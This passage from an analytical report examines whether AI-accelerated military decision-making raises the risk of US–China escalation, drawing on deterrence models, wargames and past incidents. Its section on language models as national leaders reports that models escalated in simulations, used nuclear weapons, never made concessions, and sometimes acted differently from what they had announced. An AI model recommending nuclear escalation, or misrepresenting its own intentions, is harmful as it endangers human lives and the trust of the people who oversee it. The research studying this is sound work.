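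The model also leaves out the damage that both sides would suffer whoever struck first. A war between nuclear powers could ruin both economies and destroy cities. If this adds 500 to both *F* and *S*, the threshold becomes 540/600, or 90 percent, even with the fast weapons. Nuclear deterrence works largely by making the advantage of striking first small compared with the disaster of any war. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 2014, first printed in 1989) analyzes games that remain completely stable even though striking first has an advantage. Governments can also back down, which the model doesn't allow.

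But Ellsberg noted that waiting can look worse when peace itself brings lost prestige, political failures or trouble at home. If China's leaders believed that doing nothing meant losing Taiwan for good, and counted that as a loss of 20, the threshold with *F* at 40 would drop from 40 percent to 25. A fairly small change in Taiwanese politics could therefore be as dangerous as a large improvement in targeting software.

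### Less time to check a warning

A government that fears a first strike has to find out whether one has begun, but attacks are so rare that most alarms are false. If 100 out of 100,000 unusual events (flashes, radar echoes, sudden movements) are real attacks, a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time will flag 99 of them, but also 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. An alarm then has only about a 9 percent chance of being real. If a second, independent sensor of the same accuracy checks the flagged events, it will flag 98 of the attacks and about ten of the harmless events. An event flagged by both sensors has about a 91 percent chance of being an attack.

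The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, when an attack is already more likely. If 1 event in 100 were a real attack, a single alarm would mean a 50 percent chance of attack. A government with a threshold of 80 percent would still wait for the second sensor, but one with a threshold of 40 percent would not.

How long a commander can wait depends on the weapon. An intercontinental missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that Chinese infrared satellites can detect such a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, after which large ground radars can probably confirm it. A ballistic missile from the Chinese coast reaches Okinawa in less than ten minutes. An American commander there might have time to get a second reading, but hardly enough to discuss it with Washington.

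The United States requires two kinds of sensor, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates. China has both kinds and is building the ability to launch its nuclear missiles before an enemy's first strike lands, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably doesn't require confirmation from both. Chinese researchers seem more interested in combining data from many sensors into a single quick judgment, often with machine learning.

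A combined verdict can be more accurate than any one sensor, but it may hide whether two sensors' alarms were independent. If half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, such as faulty shared software, the chance of an attack when both sound is about 16 percent. It would be 91 percent if their false alarms were independent. An officer who sees "confirmed by two sources" on the screen cannot tell which figure applies.

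Richter and Tom infer China's procedures from journal articles because the procedures are secret. They also found Chinese writers who take false alarms seriously, including one in PLA Daily in 2021 who used Cold War cases to argue against automatic nuclear retaliation. Still, they cite a survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American analysts, worried mainly about missing an attack.

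Better sensors wouldn't settle the harder question of what the other side intends. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua, gives the example of the exercises that China held around Taiwan in May 2024, days after President Lai Ching-te took office. Everyone could see the ships, but governments still had to judge whether they were watching a protest, a threat or preparations for an invasion. Phua argues that governments need less confidence to raise an alert than to explain what is happening, so they may take precautions before they understand the situation. If the United States then moves its bombers to safer bases, China may think it is preparing to attack.

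Speed matters much less to a government whose forces can survive a first strike. If its missiles are on submarines that the enemy can't find, it doesn't have to decide within eight minutes whether to launch them. In *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling wrote that both sides can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if neither has to attack first to save its weapons from being destroyed.

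### Authority to fire without asking

A headquarters that might not have time to respond, or might not survive, can authorize others in advance to act without its permission. Horowitz describes how the fear of losing a fast conventional war could push nuclear-armed states towards such pre-delegation, or towards launching on warning. The Soviet Union had a similar arrangement called Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

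In a Taiwan crisis, pre-delegation would more likely begin with conventional weapons. A destroyer's captain may have standing permission to shoot down drones that come too close, and a Chinese coastal battery may have orders to fire at certain ships if it comes under attack and loses contact. Each rule may be reasonable by itself. But if 50 ships and batteries each have a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake during the crisis, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, the chance that at least one will is about 5 percent.

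To start a war, a mistaken shot also has to hit something important, and the other government has to believe that somebody ordered it. A ship's gun destroying a drone probably wouldn't be enough, but a battery sinking a destroyer with 300 people aboard might be, especially if American officials have read that the PLA controls its units tightly from the top.

That reputation is also a reason to doubt that China would delegate much authority, and so are the recent purges of its officers. Horowitz suggests that autocratic governments might therefore prefer machines to officers, who could plot a coup. But if a machine is authorized to fire on its own after losing contact, Beijing would then have no more control over it than over an officer with the same authority.

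Americans are drawn to a flexible version of human control. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) argues for command systems that exercise "human authority at machine speed". People would approve each action when a decision could commit the country to something serious. When speed matters more, they would only supervise, but could step in. This is sensible as long as the two situations don't overlap. They would overlap if a swarm of unidentified drones approached an American carrier near Taiwan, because the crew would have seconds to respond and the response could start a war.

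Pre-delegation can also discourage a first strike. An attacker gains little by destroying a headquarters if the units under it will fight on without it, so *F* goes up. Pre-delegation therefore makes a deliberate attack less attractive but an accidental one more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how many units have the authority to fire and what they may shoot at.

### Software that reacts to software

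In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson imagines a crisis near a contested strait in the Western Pacific. Software detects unusual ship movements, combines satellite images with radar and radio signals, and warns that the other side may be preparing its missiles. Other programs reposition missile defences and draw up options for striking first. Within minutes, political leaders have a briefing with recommendations and confidence scores, although nobody knows for certain what the ships are doing.

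China's own software would detect that American missile defences had moved and their radars were on, as one would expect before an attack, and would recommend sending launchers out of their garrisons. The American programs would then detect the launchers and raise their estimate again. Every program may be working properly and each reading of the evidence may be reasonable, yet the two sides are mostly reacting to each other's reactions. If each step takes an hour, a president has time to telephone Beijing before ten steps have passed, but if each takes a minute, all ten are over before the president has finished reading the first briefing.

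Such a spiral keeps growing only if each reaction alarms the other side at least as much as the event that caused it. In Schelling's model, the spiral dies away when the two sides react weakly. The software must also be able to act on its own, or people must approve its suggestions almost automatically. Most of the two countries' known systems only make recommendations, although people in a hurry may follow them without much thought.

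Physical movement also slows escalation. A destroyer at full speed covers less than a kilometre a minute, however fast its software is. Radars, jammers, cyberattacks and drones already in the air can respond within seconds, so a runaway exchange is more plausible with them than between fleets. If two sides' jammers responded to each other automatically, they could blind both sides' sensors during a crisis without anyone having decided to do it.

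Watson's scenario is hypothetical, and it is the most speculative of these routes to war. It would become less speculative if both countries let software choose its own responses in the air and at sea.

### Networks that also carry nuclear orders

A conventional war could grow into something much worse through inadvertent escalation, in which one side's actions escalate the conflict in ways it did not intend or foresee. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, Acton (2018) warns that the nuclear command systems of the United States, China and Russia are increasingly vulnerable to conventional attack, and that each country uses some equipment for both nuclear and conventional operations.

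Both sides have good military reasons to attack such equipment. The PLA's theory of systems destruction calls for breaking an opponent's links, and the Pentagon thinks China is probably developing jammers against the extremely high frequency satellite links that American forces use. Some of those links also carry nuclear orders, so if they failed, Washington would have to consider whether China was trying to jam a carrier group's communications or to prevent nuclear retaliation.

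China could face the same problem. Talmadge (2017) argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* that American conventional strikes on missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems could make China fear for its nuclear deterrent or think a nuclear attack was coming. Limited nuclear use might then look like its least bad option. The DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, so an American crew that destroys a launcher to protect Guam may also be destroying a nuclear weapon.

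Speed makes attacks harder to interpret. If American forces hit a few radars a week, Chinese leaders could look for a pattern, and American diplomats could tell them what the strikes were for. At 1,000 targets in a day, the rate on the first day in Iran, Chinese leaders would have to guess the purpose of the strikes while losing some of the communications they needed to find it out. If one of the lost radars belonged to the early-warning system, they would also lose the independent second sensor that raises a 9 percent chance to 91 percent.

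Many experts think this danger is small. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, an article in *International Security*, examined three routes to nuclear escalation: fear of losing weapons before they can be used, accidental or unauthorised launch, and an attempt to limit damage by destroying the enemy's nuclear forces first. It judged the risk "extremely low" after looking in detail at how well China's forces would survive and how China commands them. Dennis Blair, a former American commander in the Pacific, put the likelihood of a nuclear crisis between the two countries "somewhere between nil and zero", according to Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option*.

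China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Risks and Realities of China's Nuclear Forces* says this policy has been consistent since 1964, but notes that a few Chinese analysts think a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces might make it unclear what counts as a counterattack. The Pentagon worries that China increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to discourage conventional intervention too, which makes the promise harder to interpret in a war over Taiwan.

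The argument has also changed since Talmadge wrote, because China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads. A larger force is harder to destroy, so China's leaders should be less afraid of losing it, and their submarines and mobile launchers make it easier to wait in a crisis. But China has also probably loaded more than 100 missiles into silos, where they can't move or hide, and it could lose them if it doesn't launch before an attack arrives.

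The case for a low risk is strong as long as Chinese leaders know what their forces can survive, but weaker if they are under heavy bombardment and have lost touch with some of those forces. A survey of missiles and communication links can't show what those leaders would believe in that situation.

### How speed could keep the peace

Most of these dangers arise only if a government uses the time it saves to act sooner, and it could use that time to think instead. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a missile launch faster could give leaders longer to consider a response. If an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysis takes four minutes instead of ten, leaders have 26 minutes instead of 20. The extra six minutes are enough to check another sensor or call someone who might know about a scheduled test. Fast analysis can also rule out an attack, for example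 with a new satellite image that shows the bombers still parked in their usual places.

Fast, resilient networks also make a surprise attack less worthwhile. In the small model, suppose an American headquarters can switch to another satellite within seconds and get most of its aircraft into the air before the missiles land. The loss from being struck first then falls from 100 to 50. With *F* still at 40, the threshold rises from 40 percent back to 80. China would also gain less from striking first, so its own threshold should rise. Schelling thought that a rich country might even benefit from paying for its rival's warning system, since a rival that trusts its warning is less jumpy.

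In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) similarly compared what the United States and the Soviet Union each stood to lose by striking first with nuclear weapons and by waiting. They found that the type of weapon and where it was based mattered more to stability than the number of weapons, and that simply cutting numbers could make a crisis less stable. By that reasoning, the effect of a faster force depends on whether speed helps it survive or only helps it attack.

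Political leaders still decide whether to start a war, and they dislike having their choices made for them. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have strong reasons not to hand nuclear decisions to unreliable software. A Chinese decision to invade Taiwan would probably take months and would depend on the island's politics, the economy and whether the United States would fight. A shorter kill chain wouldn't force leaders to invade, but it might make the decision easier if generals used it to promise a short war.

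Danger can make people careful. Schelling observed that a canoe, which tips more easily than a rowboat, may be safer if it stops the passengers from fighting. A Chinese leader who thinks a blockade might get out of hand has a reason not to start one, even if no American president would deliberately choose to fight a large war over it. Schelling also saw that governments can deliberately raise the shared risk until the other side gives way. If both sides try this at once with fast, partly automated forces, they have less time to stop.

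This caution depends on leaders knowing that a crisis can escape their control. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than they should. A general who believes the software can control a crisis precisely has less reason to avoid one.

### Which effect is stronger?

Horowitz thinks the answer depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is confident of this ability can keep people in charge and wait for better information, while one that isn't may be tempted by automatic responses despite their faults. By this test, the calming effects of speed should usually be stronger at the nuclear level between the United States and China. American submarines are very hard to find, and China's force is becoming harder to destroy, although its silos and its interest in launching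 on warning weaken this effect.

The conventional forces around Taiwan are in a worse position. Airfields, ports, satellites and large ships are valuable, easy to find and slow to replace, so whoever hits them first may gain a great deal. The pressure to strike early could well be stronger there, particularly if one side thinks it will lose by waiting. Schelling noted that sea between enemies favours the defender, and an invasion fleet takes days to load in full view of satellites. But missiles cross the Taiwan Strait in minutes, so the water only partly reduces the pressure.

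The effect of faster analysis also changes as a crisis develops. In the early weeks, leaders may put the chance of an attack at a few percent, far below any plausible threshold for striking first, and still have days to talk. Faster analysis then mostly helps them. It becomes dangerous once both sides have put their forces on alert and the estimates approach the threshold, because the time saved then most helps whichever side wants to shoot first.

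After the first exchange of fire, neither side can gain by striking first. The danger then comes from units with standing permission to fire, software that reacts to other software, and strikes on shared networks. Leaders who want to stop the fighting need time to reach each other, and faster targeting doesn't speed up negotiations. If a ceasefire offer takes eight hours to draft, clear with allies and deliver, a force striking at the pace of the first day in Iran will hit more than 300 additional targets before the other side has read it.

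## What do wargames and past incidents show about speed and escalation?

Nobody has publicly documented a crisis in which interactions between two armed forces' software pushed them towards war. Horowitz accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is too little evidence to measure AI's effect on stability. Arguments about that effect therefore rest on wargames and on accidents with older machines, and several of these concern something other than speed.

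### The RAND game

The RAND Corporation's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the wargame with human players that is closest to this subject. The game was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong asked whether decisions at machine speed would also make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

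An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. This had little effect, because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fire without human approval, while China only watched.

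China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank a Japanese cargo ship with nobody aboard. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the allied fleets around the Senkakus, the damaged fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

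In the wargame, China left many battlefield decisions to AI but had sailors in the submarine, while the allies mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines in the line of fire. RAND considered the allies' arrangement less likely to escalate, since people could step in and the first losses would be equipment rather than lives. But that arrangement also left the allies reacting to China for most of the game.

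RAND lists among its findings that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but this is hard to find in the published sequence of moves. The one-ship blockade would have been just as puzzling if China had acted more slowly. China seems to have attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft because that looked low-risk, and the allies apparently sank the submarine on purpose, after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. RAND describes its report as exploratory, and one game without a slower version for comparison cannot separate the effect of speed from that of confusion.

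### Later games with people

A later experiment had a comparison group, but it did not vary speed either. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the think tank CSIS recruited 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, and put them in charge of Green, an invented nuclear power. Green's ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did, first with limited strikes on Orange and then with large conventional attacks that also hit Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases. It randomly assigned the players to two groups, only one of which knew how much Purple relied on AI.

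The groups handled the early crisis in much the same way and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. The only significant difference came in the last round, when players who knew less about Purple's AI retaliated more forcefully with conventional weapons. They hoped a strong response would make up for what they didn't know and end the fighting sooner.

CSIS argues that these results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with about 15 players in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. For example, if 30 percent of one group chose a forceful response, nearly 80 percent of the other would have to do the same for a standard test to detect the difference four times in five. The experiment also varied only what players knew about a rival's software, and the software took no actions.

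During the game, some experienced players wanted to attack the part of Purple's network that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice, which might have made Purple more dangerous.

Caution does not always keep the peace, either. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a wargame about Taiwan from NSI, an institute at George Mason University, compared an American national security council made up of people with one that relied on AI. The human council was more aggressive early on. It escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war, but decided not to use force to defend the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu. China backed down against the human council but invaded Taiwan when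 it faced the more measured AI council. This is a single comparison, and other players might have produced the opposite result.

Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, came closer to testing speed by putting people under time pressure. As they expected, people in their experiment favoured deterrence when they relied on gut feeling, and diplomacy and cooperation when they thought carefully, although scholars usually treat deterrence as the product of careful calculation. A survey of thinking styles and an analysis of what American officials wrote and said during the Cold War supported the same conclusion. A shorter deadline could therefore make leaders more willing to threaten. It is less certain that it would make them more willing to attack, since a threat can also prevent a war.

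Researchers at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security put students and Washington policy professionals in virtual-reality headsets and had them play a president with 15 minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. In their summary, the researchers doubt that a real president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes. They had no comparison group with an hour to decide, so the time limit may not explain the result. The list of options could matter as much. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when "no launch" is on the list, but that most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. A program that produces ten attack plans in eight seconds could have the same effect if it doesn't list waiting as an option.

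### Language models as national leaders

Language models have become the most common players in this research because they can play hundreds of games in the time it takes to assemble one team of experts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at times, often suddenly, and some built up arms against each other even when the game began without a conflict. The models rarely used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison, and one of the five models had never been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

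In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people. They split 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. The teams first set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they had to plan a response after the president had used the weapon and it had misfired, killing some of the Chinese militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played simulated teams in the same scenario.

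The study's results were mixed, though other researchers often cite it as finding that models are more aggressive than people. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o chose nine. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the new weapon pick out targets automatically, but all three models also tended to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. The models imitated people poorly in other ways. Their simulated debates were oddly harmonious, and it made no significant difference whether the players were supposed to be pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". The experts chose much the same rules whether they heard that the weapon was accurate or not.

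These models are long obsolete, and neither study varied how quickly anyone had to decide. A newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), appears to have done so. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Nine games had no stated deadline, and in the other 12 the scenario set a turn by which the crisis would end.

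The deadline seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four it played against the other two models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude escalated about as far in both kinds of game and always stopped short of all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because random accidents that Payne had built into the game raised its already extreme choices to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once, on the fourth turn. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions.

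But Payne's deadline limited the number of turns left without reducing the time the models had to think. A player who is losing on the last turn risks little by making a desperate gamble, however long it considers the move. That player is more like a government that expects to lose Taiwan for good if it waits than a commander with four minutes to judge an alarm. Ellsberg's calculation also covers the government's case. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios' stories may account for some of the difference.

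Larger tests have since shown how unstable a model's choices can be. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models thousands of variants of 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those GLM answers were threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models more likely to choose nuclear options.

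Even the language of the question can affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and only the language varies. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The rules of the game may explain much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report three small tests at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis when they could set their own goals and describe their moves freely, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They began using nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its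 own terms. League and Dawson admit that a few runs can't show whether the goal, the free choice of moves or the models themselves explain the results. If the goal caused the escalation, a headquarters that told its software to win quickly might get escalation however fast or slowly the software made decisions.

There is also no fixed human standard against which to judge the models. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on survey experiments that began in 2019, finds no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war. People's choices depended heavily on the situation, how they thought about it and their own quirks.

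### Minutes to decide

Real incidents have the opposite weakness to experiments. The stakes and the deadlines were real, but each event happened only once.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that relations were already terrible because the Soviet military had shot down a commercial airliner three weeks earlier. A missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction, and later said he had decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

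Petrov could take five minutes to doubt the warning because he had thirty minutes. An American commander on Okinawa would have far less time. The case is weaker evidence that the world nearly ended, since Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. Most of the details also come from Petrov himself.

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had much less time. On 3 July 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard the airliner. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. But a sailor had also picked up a military code, probably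 from another aircraft on the ground, and the crew came to believe that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The airliner did not answer their radio warnings.

Time pressure made it harder to notice the mistake. Yet the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, watched the same aircraft for the same few minutes and judged it no threat. Unlike the *Vincennes*, the *Sides* was not in a gunfight, so stress and expectation may have mattered as much as the lack of time. The error also did not lead to escalation. Iran did not attack American forces in response, and it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq later that month.

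The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are better evidence that haste itself can kill. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Believing they were under attack, they fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later, in the case that Johnson describes, another Patriot unit mistook an American F-18 for a ballistic missile.

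People were in the loop both times, but as CNAS (2026) points out, automation contributed to their failure to understand how the system worked. Real attacks were also rare, as they are for early-warning systems. A Pentagon advisory board later counted nine enemy missiles that Patriots had engaged, compared with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. After the second shootdown, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. Because the victims were allies, neither case shows how an enemy would have reacted.

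### Programs trading with programs

None of those incidents involved one side's software reacting to another's. The usual example of such a reaction comes from the stock market. At 2:32 in the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a trading program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for an American fund company. High-frequency trading programs bought many of them and traded them back and forth, exchanging more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while hardly adding to their own holdings. The Dow Jones index had already been sliding for hours, and it lost about 600 of the day's nearly 1,000 points in five minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* wrongly puts the whole 9 percent fall within those five minutes.

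Some people worsened the crash by selling, and others switched off their programs because they no longer trusted the prices, which left fewer buyers. At 2:45, the futures exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and recovered most of the sudden fall within about 20 minutes.

This crash is the strongest real evidence that programs can drive each other to extremes faster than people can follow, even if each is doing what its owner wanted. The recovery after such a short pause suggests that speed was part of the problem, because nothing about the companies had changed in five seconds. But falling prices eventually attract bargain hunters, and nothing similar calms a conflict after a destroyer is sunk. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards, and one exchange could stop everyone at once, which no authority can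 do to two opposing armies.

### Eleven days on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter flew too close to an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from China's Hainan island, and the two collided, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The American crew had only minutes to save their badly damaged aircraft and landed it at a Chinese military airfield. They reported the collision themselves, and software played no significant part in how either government understood or handled it.

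China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. At first, Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and about 12 hours passed before one met him. American diplomats did not see the crew until the third day. Each government publicly blamed the other, which made it harder for either to back down. The two sides then spent days arguing over the wording of a letter. In the final version, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. China then released the crew.

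Slow communication did some harm at first, and a call answered in the first hour might have shortened the dispute. Slow decisions helped, because they gave both governments time to find wording that China could treat as an apology and the United States could deny was one. This worked partly because neither side expected an attack. The case cannot show what 12 hours of silence would do if both sides had missiles ready and each thought the other might fire first.

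### How to test speed itself

Nearly all the evidence that fast military software escalates conflicts comes from simulations, where no lives are at stake. In the real cases, people and machines made mistakes under pressure, but none of these cases started a war. Among the studies with human participants, only the one by Rathbun and colleagues varied how much time participants had.

A better experiment would vary only the time allowed for each decision. Teams of officers and officials would play the same Taiwan crisis with the same reports and the same options, including waiting. Some teams, chosen at random, would have ten minutes for each decision, and others would have an hour. Extra time in a real crisis usually brings extra information, so a third group would also have an hour but receive a new satellite image halfway through. Comparing the first two groups would show how time pressure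 affects decisions, and comparing the last two would show how much the new information helps.

If 10 percent of the teams given an hour attacked first and 25 percent of those given ten minutes did, the experiment would need about 100 teams in each of its three groups, or 300 in total, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Lamparth and colleagues assembled 48 teams.

Software needs a separate test, because telling a language model to hurry is different from making two systems react to each other quickly. Researchers could connect two command programs in a simulated crisis, let a human team on each side step in, and have every response take effect immediately, after ten minutes or after an hour. They would have to run each version many times, since the same model often gives different answers, and keep the goals and the list of moves fixed, since League and Dawson suspect these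 matter most. If an hour's delay prevented most of the fights, speed would be the problem. If the fights were just as common, the researchers should look at what the programs recommend.

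## What limits on speed exist, and what others are proposed?

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, according to a Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

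The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software may still detect a launch, judge whether it is real and draw up the list of responses. A president with four minutes to accept or reject a program's recommendation would still count as in control under this wording. Neither government offered a way to verify the other's compliance, and it is hard to think of one, since an officer who weighs a recommendation looks the same from abroad as one who approves it without thinking.

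On conventional weapons, Biden and Xi agreed only to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China had used the same phrase in a 2021 position paper.

The American rules behind the statement have since become less clear. In October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum on AI in national security and restated that a human should always be "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024). Accompanying guidance barred agencies from using AI to remove that human. President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it calls for a classified annex that may. Nothing suggests that Trump wants machines to launch missiles,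 but Chinese analysts would now have trouble finding the American rule.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its last major revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars in a ten-kilometre square for one hour may have exercised enough judgement by choosing the square, the hour and the kind of target.

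The directive does slow some things down. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. But supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review, so American policy already treats fast defence differently from fast attack.

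Targeting software such as Maven mostly falls outside the directive because a person formally makes the decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Besides checking whether the missile works, the Pentagon would then have to ask what happens when a wrong label passes through three programs before anyone sees it.

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising fast adoption. Trump also asked for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to object to a rapid rewrite and ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use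 their own judgement (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller change, mainly to the definitions, because people now use "autonomous weapon" for several different things.

The push for speed may also loosen the rules over time. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), summarising Western press reports of an internal Pentagon document, says that revised American targeting doctrine still has humans initiate action. But the doctrine reportedly allows a later move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control, and warns that the pace of future wars may require full autonomy. Sputnik is a poor source on the Pentagon, so the exact wording is uncertain.

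Some in Congress want firmer rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require ways to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, records of how they selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, called the bill's path through Congress uncertain because the House version left more to the Pentagon. Alongside these controls, the Senate draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

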